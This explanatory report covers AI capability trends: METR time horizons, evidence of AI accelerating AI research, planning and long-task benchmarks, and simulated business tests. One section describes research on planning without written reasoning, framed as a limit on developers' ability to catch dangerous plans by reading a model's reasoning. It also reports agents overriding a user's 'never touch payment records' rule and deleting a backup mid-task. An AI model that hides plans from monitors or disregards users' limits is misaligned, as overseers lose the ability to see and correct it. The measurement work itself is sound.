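Other critics question whether the chart should have this vertical axis at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026) and Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026). They note that many critics ask whether the tasks represent real work, whether a single number can describe a model's ability, and whether human time means the same thing on every task.

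METR concedes much of this, including that its tasks are tidier than real work. It defends the trend by pointing to similar growth it found in other fields, but the evidence from one of them is weak. Nguyen and Fithian recount that, on a set of video-understanding tasks, METR found that the time people take to do a task was a poor predictor of AI success, and concluded that the measure wasn't sound there. The time people take does predict success well on the software tasks, where the exponential claim has the best support.

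More data would help less with the problem that Lewis's title raises, because capability has no natural unit and the shape of its growth depends on the unit chosen. The same results show exponential growth when measured in hours and linear growth when measured in ability. If capability is measured as the share of a fixed set of tasks that models complete, growth has to slow as that share approaches 100%. METR can reply that hours are at least a unit everyone understands, and anyone who wants to know when models will manage week-long tasks needs an answer in hours. But because the exponential depends on the choice of hours, it can't by itself support a claim that AI is becoming more intelligent at an ever-increasing rate.

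### Why the pace picked up

Reinforcement learning is one explanation for the faster growth since 2024. In this training, a model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and successful behaviour becomes more likely. It suits tasks like METR's, whose results a program can check. Developers once used only a small share of their computing power for it, so they could quickly increase the amount many times over. Once it takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. If this explanation is right, the speed-up is temporary, and doubling times should drift back towards seven months.

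*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, revisited the idea that more reinforcement learning could bring very fast progress that year, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The post found no very large jumps and estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 figure suggests that the predicted slowdown hasn't come yet either. It could still come, since nobody outside the companies knows how much further they can expand this kind of training.

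The other explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

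METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

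Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case for a doubled pace therefore depends mostly on one index, and the case for AI as the cause depends largely on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks.

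*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these two count equally, output rises with the square root of the work put in. Researchers working four times as fast would then double the rate of discovery, and those working nine times as fast would triple it. As the easy ideas run out, the speed-up must be larger still, and Cotra's very uncertain figure is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

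The two explanations fit different periods. Doubling times had already shortened by 2024 and 2025, when METR thinks AI was not yet contributing much to research, so AI-assisted research can't explain most of the bend in the chart. It could explain any faster growth in time horizons from late 2025 onwards.

### Whether a second index agrees

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks using item-response theory. It covers more kinds of test than METR's suite, but its points have no everyday meaning. Because it measures ability rather than human time, a straight-line rise on the index corresponds to an exponential rise in METR's time horizons. If progress accelerated, the line would get steeper.

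The index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. This supports the view that METR's shorter doubling times since 2024 are not just the result of new tasks. The support is limited because both measures rely on automatically scored tests, often of the kind that companies train their models to do well on.

The evidence for a second acceleration, since October 2025, is less consistent. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

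METR's horizons show little sign of a similar acceleration. If they had sped up as much as Anthropic's scores on the index, their doubling time since October 2025 should be about half its earlier value. METR's estimates for models since 2024 are 89 and 109 days, so the doubling time should now be about 45 to 55 days. In December 2025 METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a horizon of 5.3 hours in version 1.1, and eleven months later the best models had horizons of about 40 hours. That is 2.9 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. The uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon gives a range of 2.9 to 6.4 months, and even the low end, about 88 days, is well above 45 to 55 days.

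The chart and METR's assessment could differ for several reasons. The chart covers public models from every developer, while the assessment also drew on data about Anthropic's unreleased models. The suite changed during those eleven months, and the 40-hour figure is approximate. For now, though, the horizons fit a fast, steady exponential better than one that is still accelerating.

### How the forecasts did

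*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumed faster-than-exponential growth and projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August, a commenter on tdo's thread called the result strong evidence against the curve, and another noted that coding benchmark scores were also behind the scenario. The commenters were right about 2025, since even in February 2026 METR's fit gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about an hour.

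The scenario has done better at predicting AI research itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. But the internal company data that Naam cites show far shorter horizons than the scenario assumed.

Forecasts based on the old seven-month trend underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026, Understanding AI calculated that models would complete 40-hour tasks in 2027 if task length kept doubling every six or seven months. Models did so by November 2026.

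In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, which assumed a faster trend than that of 2019 to 2025. Extending the earlier trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. Cotra abandoned the forecast within weeks, partly because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. It no longer seemed plausible to Cotra that, after ten more months of progress, agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. The best models ended up near the top of the original range. The forecast was therefore too low, but not badly wrong, since a good forecaster should expect one result in five to be at least that high.

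Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 over the eleven months to November 2026 gives about 17 hours with METR's 196-day doubling time, 32 hours with its 131-day one and 73 hours with its 89-day one. The reported figure of about 40 hours is closest to the 131-day trend, which METR had estimated from models since 2023.

Cotra makes a much bolder extrapolation in the November post, saying that the naive projection is superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones. Such growth would be faster than exponential, and METR's doubling times would have to fall well below three months during 2027.

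## Testing whether a model can make a plan and carry it out

An agent's time horizon doesn't distinguish bad planning from bad execution, but researchers can test the two separately. To test planning, they ask a model for a complete plan and check whether it would work. To test execution, they give the model a correct plan and count how many steps it completes before it makes a mistake.

### Plans that a program can check

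A formal planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

Suppose a robot hand can hold one block at a time. It can lift only a block that has nothing on top, and it can put that block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. At the start, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

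It is tempting to move C out of the way and put A on B immediately, since that achieves half of the goal. But the hand then has to take A off again before it can put B on C. The shortest plan builds the tower from the bottom:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | Hand empty, nothing on C | Hand holds C |
| Put C on the table | Hand holds C | All three blocks on the table |
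| Lift B | Hand empty, nothing on B | Hand holds B |
| Put B on C | Hand holds B, nothing on C | B on C |
| Lift A | Hand empty, nothing on A | Hand holds A |
| Put A on B | Hand holds A, nothing on B | A on B, B on C |

A program called a validator checks such a plan one action at a time. It checks that the current state meets the action's preconditions, then updates the state with the action's effects. If the plan left out the second action, the validator would reject it at "lift B", because the hand would still be holding C. After the last action, the validator checks whether the goal has been met. Checking a plan takes very little time, even if it has a thousand steps. Finding one can be much harder, because the number of possible arrangements rises steeply with the number of blocks.

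### Language models against classical planners

In 2023, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University published PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. Its block problems have at most five blocks, and none needs more than 16 steps, but the models of the time could not solve them reliably. In 2024, the group published its conclusion in a paper whose title begins "LLMs can't plan". Other researchers got similar results. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) gave several models 160 problems written in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a valid plan for 17% of them, while a classical planner solved 86%.

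Critics also suspected that models were repeating familiar patterns, since the internet contains many block-stacking puzzles, and tested this by renaming the actions and relations. Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, replaced "pick up" with "attack", "put down" with "succumb" and "on top of" with "craves". The puzzle stays the same, and a classical planner solves it just as easily because it treats names as arbitrary labels. The language model they tested tended to ignore the new vocabulary and use the ordinary block-stacking actions instead.

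Newer language models can plan, contrary to earlier findings. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) used eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. They generated 45 new tasks of each kind, which reduces the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model got one attempt per task and no tools, while each classical planner got 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. Any valid plan counted, even if it had unnecessary steps.

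The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360, first with ordinary names and then with every name replaced by a random string.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
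| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner. That lead is small, and with only one attempt per task it is safer to call the two level. Their strengths differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about planetary rovers that collect samples, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31.

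The language models did best on tasks where the same pattern of actions repeats. In block stacking, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, which works for any number of blocks but wastes moves. Several plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift carrying passengers. A lift can carry people one at a time with about four actions each, so a plan of that length may repeat one simple routine hundreds of times. Writing it requires keeping very accurate track of the steps, but not necessarily looking far ahead.

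With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a puzzle from its structure alone, for instance by noticing that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban, a well-known box-pushing game. It did this for only four of the eight kinds of problem. It lost a net seven tasks on those four kinds and a net seven on the other four, which suggests that it didn't rely on recognising the puzzle. If it had, its score should have fallen much more on the kinds it never recognised. GPT-5 lost a quarter of its solved tasks, so familiar names still help some models a lot.

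The study has no human results. It compares models with classical planners, specialised programs that set a demanding standard. These planners typically solve tasks within seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. They are also still far better at finding the shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require. A classical planner is usually the better choice for a problem that can be written in PDDL, so the result matters more for problems that nobody has written down this way.

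### Plans that require finding things out

A formal planning problem states every relevant fact at the start, but someone planning a holiday has to look up train times and opening hours and keep the whole trip within budget.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on travel and shopping tasks. In the 120 travel tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version, the agent searches databases of trains, hotels, restaurants and sights, then writes a schedule accurate to the minute with a list of costs. In the 120 shopping tasks, it fills a basket as cheaply as possible under rules about sizes, delivery times and coupons. The cheapest basket may include a more expensive item that makes a coupon valid. The researchers adjusted the databases so that each task has exactly one best solution, and a program scores the answers.

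Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the March 2026 leaderboard of Qwen's *DeepPlanning*, with 58.9% of tasks entirely correct. It scored 61.5% on travel, compared with 22.7% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Qwen corrected wrong answers in the shopping half of the test before publishing the new leaderboard, which accounts for some of the change in shopping scores.

The travel scores also show why partial credit can mislead. A plan has to meet eight requirements for a feasible trip and satisfy all of the user's wishes. GPT-5.2 met 88.5% of the feasibility requirements on average and satisfied the user's wishes 83.3% of the time. If these failures were independent, 31% of its plans (0.885⁸ × 0.833) would meet all nine conditions, which is close to the actual 35%. Opus 4.6 had slightly lower averages, 86.1% and 80.3%, but far more of its plans were entirely correct, so its mistakes must have been concentrated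 in fewer plans. The share of fully correct plans is the better measure because one impossible connection strands a traveller even if the rest of the schedule is good.

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Opus 4.5. The most common problem was that the parts of the plan didn't fit together. For example, activities overlapped, or the agent chose a poor combination of items and coupons. The agent also missed limits that the user hadn't mentioned, such as when it booked a flight for four people with only two seats left. These are planning failures, but some runs failed earlier because the agent never looked up the information it needed.

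*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a game in which the player starts at one Wikipedia page and has to reach another by clicking links. The model sees the titles of up to 50 links and has 30 moves. It can't see the map of links, so it has to guess from general knowledge where a page might lead. Gemini 3.1 won 96% of easy games, where the shortest route is three or four links, but 29% of hard games, where it is seven or eight. GPT-5 won 15% of the hard games and Opus 4.6 won 16%.

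In the games that Ziomek and colleagues inspected, the models usually started sensibly by heading for broad topics with many links. When this didn't work, they often looped instead of trying another route. The prompt lists every page visited so far, so forgetting doesn't explain the loops. But the prompt omits the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has to work out its plan again at every click. The scaffold may therefore cause some of the failures.

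Results for a newer model show how large this effect can be. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover how an unfamiliar environment works, and what its goal is, by acting in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model saved. With a scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used context compaction, it scored 99.9%, despite a lower reasoning setting. The low scores from February 2026 on hard WikiRace games are therefore weak evidence about what current models could do with a better scaffold.

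Models can also fail on long problems when they are given all the information they need. *LongCoT* contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and a checkable answer, but solving it takes many interdependent steps, which can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Models can handle each step on its own, but when the benchmark was released, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim found a similar pattern in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*. They tested eight reasoning models on logic problems up to 22 deductions deep, and all eight fell to the level of guessing as the depth grew.

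### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, it completes them 90% of the time. The number of steps at which the chance falls to one half is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that time horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially while gains in step accuracy get smaller and smaller. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate is enough to double the length.

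The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that the model never recovers from an error. Real agents violate the last assumption whenever they run a test, find a fault and fix it.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks, with minutes of human time in place of steps. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive material, with a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon *h*:

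*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve declines more slowly. The table compares the two predictions for GPT-5, based on its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
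|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 0.0005% | 9% |

The two curves are so close on short tasks that noisy data could hardly distinguish them, but for tasks that take a working week they differ by a factor of more than 10,000. A constant failure rate also implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR's fits gave ratios of 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 14 for Opus 4.6.

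Ord has since revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. The analysis suggests that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds, so agents do better than a constant rate predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The logistic curve differs from the constant-rate curve in the same way.

An agent's failure rate can fall as a task goes on even if the agent doesn't become more careful. Suppose an agent lacks knowledge it needs for half of all tasks and fails those almost immediately, while on the rest it fails at a low, constant rate. Across all tasks, its failures will be frequent at the start and rare later. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks fit this explanation.

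### Supplying the plan

To isolate execution, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result.

In the first experiment, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more often than not. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first turn, so a test of single steps would have missed the difference.

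Mistakes also became more frequent as the task went on. This might have been because the record of past turns was getting longer, or because the models were seeing their own earlier errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record, making all the answers correct in one version and a chosen share wrong in others. When the record had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. The models, including the largest ones, did worse as the researchers inserted more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that models trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

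Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up even four numbers without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

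A short computer program could do these sums perfectly, whereas real tasks have many possible actions and often several good plans. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on this test is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long tasks in real work. But their experiments show that a model can fail a long task even when it has the right plan and can do every step.

In *SokoBench*, Monti and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models tools that check and solve formal planning problems. The tools led to only modest improvements, which suggests that finding the plan was not the main difficulty. Monti and colleagues suspect that the models struggle to count and to keep track of long but simple sequences, which they must also do to describe the problem correctly to the tools.

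### Failures as agents' tasks get longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in more realistic settings. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They measured a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent that repeats a failed action doesn't make the task count as longer.

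Across more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success generally held steady when tasks were lengthened slightly, then dropped sharply as they grew longer. The drop came almost immediately for robot tasks and early for website tasks, but later for those involving operating systems and databases. If the chance of failure at each step were constant, success would instead fall fastest at the start. Errors may have made further errors more likely, as they did in the experiments with running totals, or the added steps may have been harder than the original ones.

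Wang and colleagues then used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. In a typical planning error, an agent deletes a database backup before it has finished copying the data. In a typical case of forgetting, a user tells the agent never to touch the payment records, but much later the agent proposes changing them, even though the instruction is still in its context. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgetting become dominant on long tasks, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems.

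This conclusion is less secure than the finding that performance drops. The researchers checked their sorting of failures against human judgement on only 40 failed runs. Two human experts often disagreed about the cause, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The types of failure also overlap, since an agent that forgets a rule will then make a bad plan. The models tested are also old, and METR's time horizons have grown from a few hours for GPT-5 to about a week, although better scaffolds may have contributed as well as better models.

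### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The models failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size, and the researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same simple rule solves it for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would write a perfect list only about 36% of the time, even if its plan was correct. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, which would take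 more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move.

Critics objected that the models had run into limits on how much they could write. Sinha and colleagues added that the models followed a correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so they must have had the right plan and failed to carry it out. A tester can check whether a model can produce the plan by asking it for a short program that prints the moves. Even if the program works, the model may still fail a user who needs it to carry out a thousand moves by itself.

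In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on tasks with random names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It may have failed some of those tasks because it ran out of tokens, in which case the 231 it solved understate its planning ability.

### Planning without written reasoning

Most of the strong results above come from models that write out their reasoning first, but models can also plan to some extent inside the calculations that produce each word. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet, it internally represented "rabbit" as a possible last word before it began the line. When they suppressed that word inside the model, it wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the choice of ending shaped the words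 before it, although the plan covered only one line of verse.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how much models can do without chain-of-thought reasoning by making them answer immediately. GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. These horizons doubled about once a year, much more slowly than METR's. The researchers' median forecast was that they could exceed seven minutes by 2028.

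GPT-6 Astra appears to have passed that mark. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, based on tests from September 2026, and reports that the UK's AI Security Institute got about 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The estimate is rough because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. A direct fit to the 31 with short answers gave 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that had almost no upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. The assumption is plausible for the longest tasks, but the estimate depends heavily on how many such benchmarks they add.

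Astra's horizon is much shorter on the puzzles that most resemble planning. Psychologists test planning with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people rearrange balls on pegs. Astra solved 70% of these problems without written reasoning, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5, but its horizon was only about 20 seconds on them and roughly a minute on chess puzzles. Its overall figure is higher because it does far better on other tasks, such as competition mathematics and decoding hidden messages.

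Ward and colleagues study this ability because developers read models' written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, and would miss a plan that a model never writes down. Twenty seconds' worth of silent planning isn't enough to work out a complicated scheme in one go. But an agent on a long task can plan silently again at every step, and none of these tests measures how much it could achieve by building on its earlier actions.

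## Giving a model a simulated business to run

Researchers test a model's business strategy by putting it in charge of a simulated company and counting the money at the end. People who run a business have to decide what to aim for and may not learn for months whether they chose well, whereas a planning puzzle comes with a goal and an answer that a program can check in seconds.

Suppose the baker starts a bread subscription. Every month she spends £1,000 on leaflets and free loaves, which brings in ten new subscribers. Each subscriber earns her £15 a month after costs, but she doesn't know how quickly they will cancel. The table shows her total profit so far at two cancellation rates.

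| Time since the start | 10% cancel each month | 20% cancel each month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −£2,160 | −£2,210 |
| 12 months | −£3,690 | −£5,790 |
| 36 months | £4,800 | −£12,000 |

After three months the two businesses look almost the same. The first hint of trouble is that two of the first ten subscribers leave instead of one, which could easily be chance. She has only lost money so far, but she can't yet tell whether quitting for that reason would mean abandoning a good business or carrying on would mean putting more money into a bad one. Mistakes also compound. Stale bread in spring leads to cancellations, which leave less money for leaflets in summer and fewer subscribers in autumn.

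### A vending machine for a year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It looks for suppliers on the internet, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the deal after agreeing to it, and even a trusted one can go out of business. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

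None of these jobs is hard by itself, but a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In an earlier version, described in *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered or went into "meltdown" loops, long tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context filled up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to have caused them.

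Today's best models no longer fail in this way. According to Andon Labs, they use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of getting worse, and they get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with newer scores from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each score is an average of five or six runs.

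| Model | Final balance | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 70% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 35% |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is an estimate, not a score that people achieved in the same test, so it shows that models have a lot of room to improve but not how far they are behind a typical shopkeeper.

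The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and a straight line fits the record-setting models well. If that continued, the best score would reach $63,000 in almost five years. Time horizons have grown exponentially instead, but profit and human time are different scales, and a given improvement in skill needn't add the same amount to both. Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 made less than half as much.

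### Dishonest clients and too many jobs

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives models a harder company to run. The agent starts with $200,000 and manages eight employees for a simulated year. It picks jobs from a marketplace, each with a fee and a deadline, and assigns employees to them. About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer good fees, but once the agent accepts a job, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The agent has to work out which clients are dishonest from its own failed jobs.

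Finishing jobs for an honest client builds trust, which can eventually halve the work that client's later jobs require, but each job also slightly reduces the other clients' trust. The best approach is therefore to find one or two good clients early and stay with them. The agent sees only the last 20 turns of its history, so it has to use a notes file to keep information for longer.

Twelve models ran the company three times each. Five finished with more than $200,000 on average, but only three did so consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 (from the Chinese company Zhipu) $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 more than $1 million.

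The study's rule-based baseline always takes the best-paid job, puts the whole staff on it and waits. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like this baseline. It repeated the same four commands every turn and failed all twelve jobs it took from dishonest clients, yet it averaged $394,000. A model can therefore almost double its money in this simulation with very little strategy, so the difference between $394,000 and $1.27 million is a better measure of the value of good strategy than the difference between profit and loss.

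Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the danger of taking on too many jobs at once. Employees who work on several jobs split their time between them. Suppose two jobs would each take the whole staff ten days, and each is due twelve days after the agent accepts it. The agent can meet both deadlines by finishing the first job before accepting the second, but if it accepts both on the first day and splits the staff evenly, both jobs finish on day 20 and fail.

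Early in one run, Sonnet wrote in its notes a correct formula for checking whether the staff could finish a job in time, and a rule to do one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. It averaged about seven jobs under way at once, with a peak of sixteen, and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Seven of its 17 failed jobs would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them.

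The instructions may be partly responsible. All the models were told to run several jobs at once when possible, which conflicts with the rule Sonnet wrote for itself. But they were also told that staff would split their time, and no other model averaged more than 2.5 jobs at once. Sonnet probably gave one sentence of its instructions too much weight relative to what it had worked out for itself.

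He et al. call note-taking the strongest predictor of success. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had listed the dishonest clients by around turn 25. But writing notes isn't enough. Sonnet updated its notes more often per turn than GLM-5 and did far worse. Grok 4.20 recorded that it was running out of money, then took a job from a client whose jobs had always failed when it had six days of cash left. Even Opus once accepted work from a client on its blacklist.

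Showing models more of their history didn't solve the problem. Three of the four models tested did better with 30 turns of history than with 20, but got sharply worse with more than 30. The fourth, GPT-5.4, did best with 20. This fits Petersson's finding that models lose coherence for reasons other than a lack of memory.

### A software company for 500 days

CEO-Bench, the simulation by Chen and colleagues that most models failed, requires larger investments that take longer to pay back. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the company's cash after 500 days. It can use 34 tools to set prices, advertise, improve the product, buy computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also search a database of 19 tables for signs of how the business is doing.

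The simulation contains 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. The agent can't see these limits. A customer who finds no plan good enough cancels when the next bill is due. Cutting spending on customer support saves money immediately but leads to cancellations later. Unhappy customers then damage the company's reputation, which makes new customers harder to attract.

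The table shows some of the sixteen models. Each had three runs.

| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | – | $15.8 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $71,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 |
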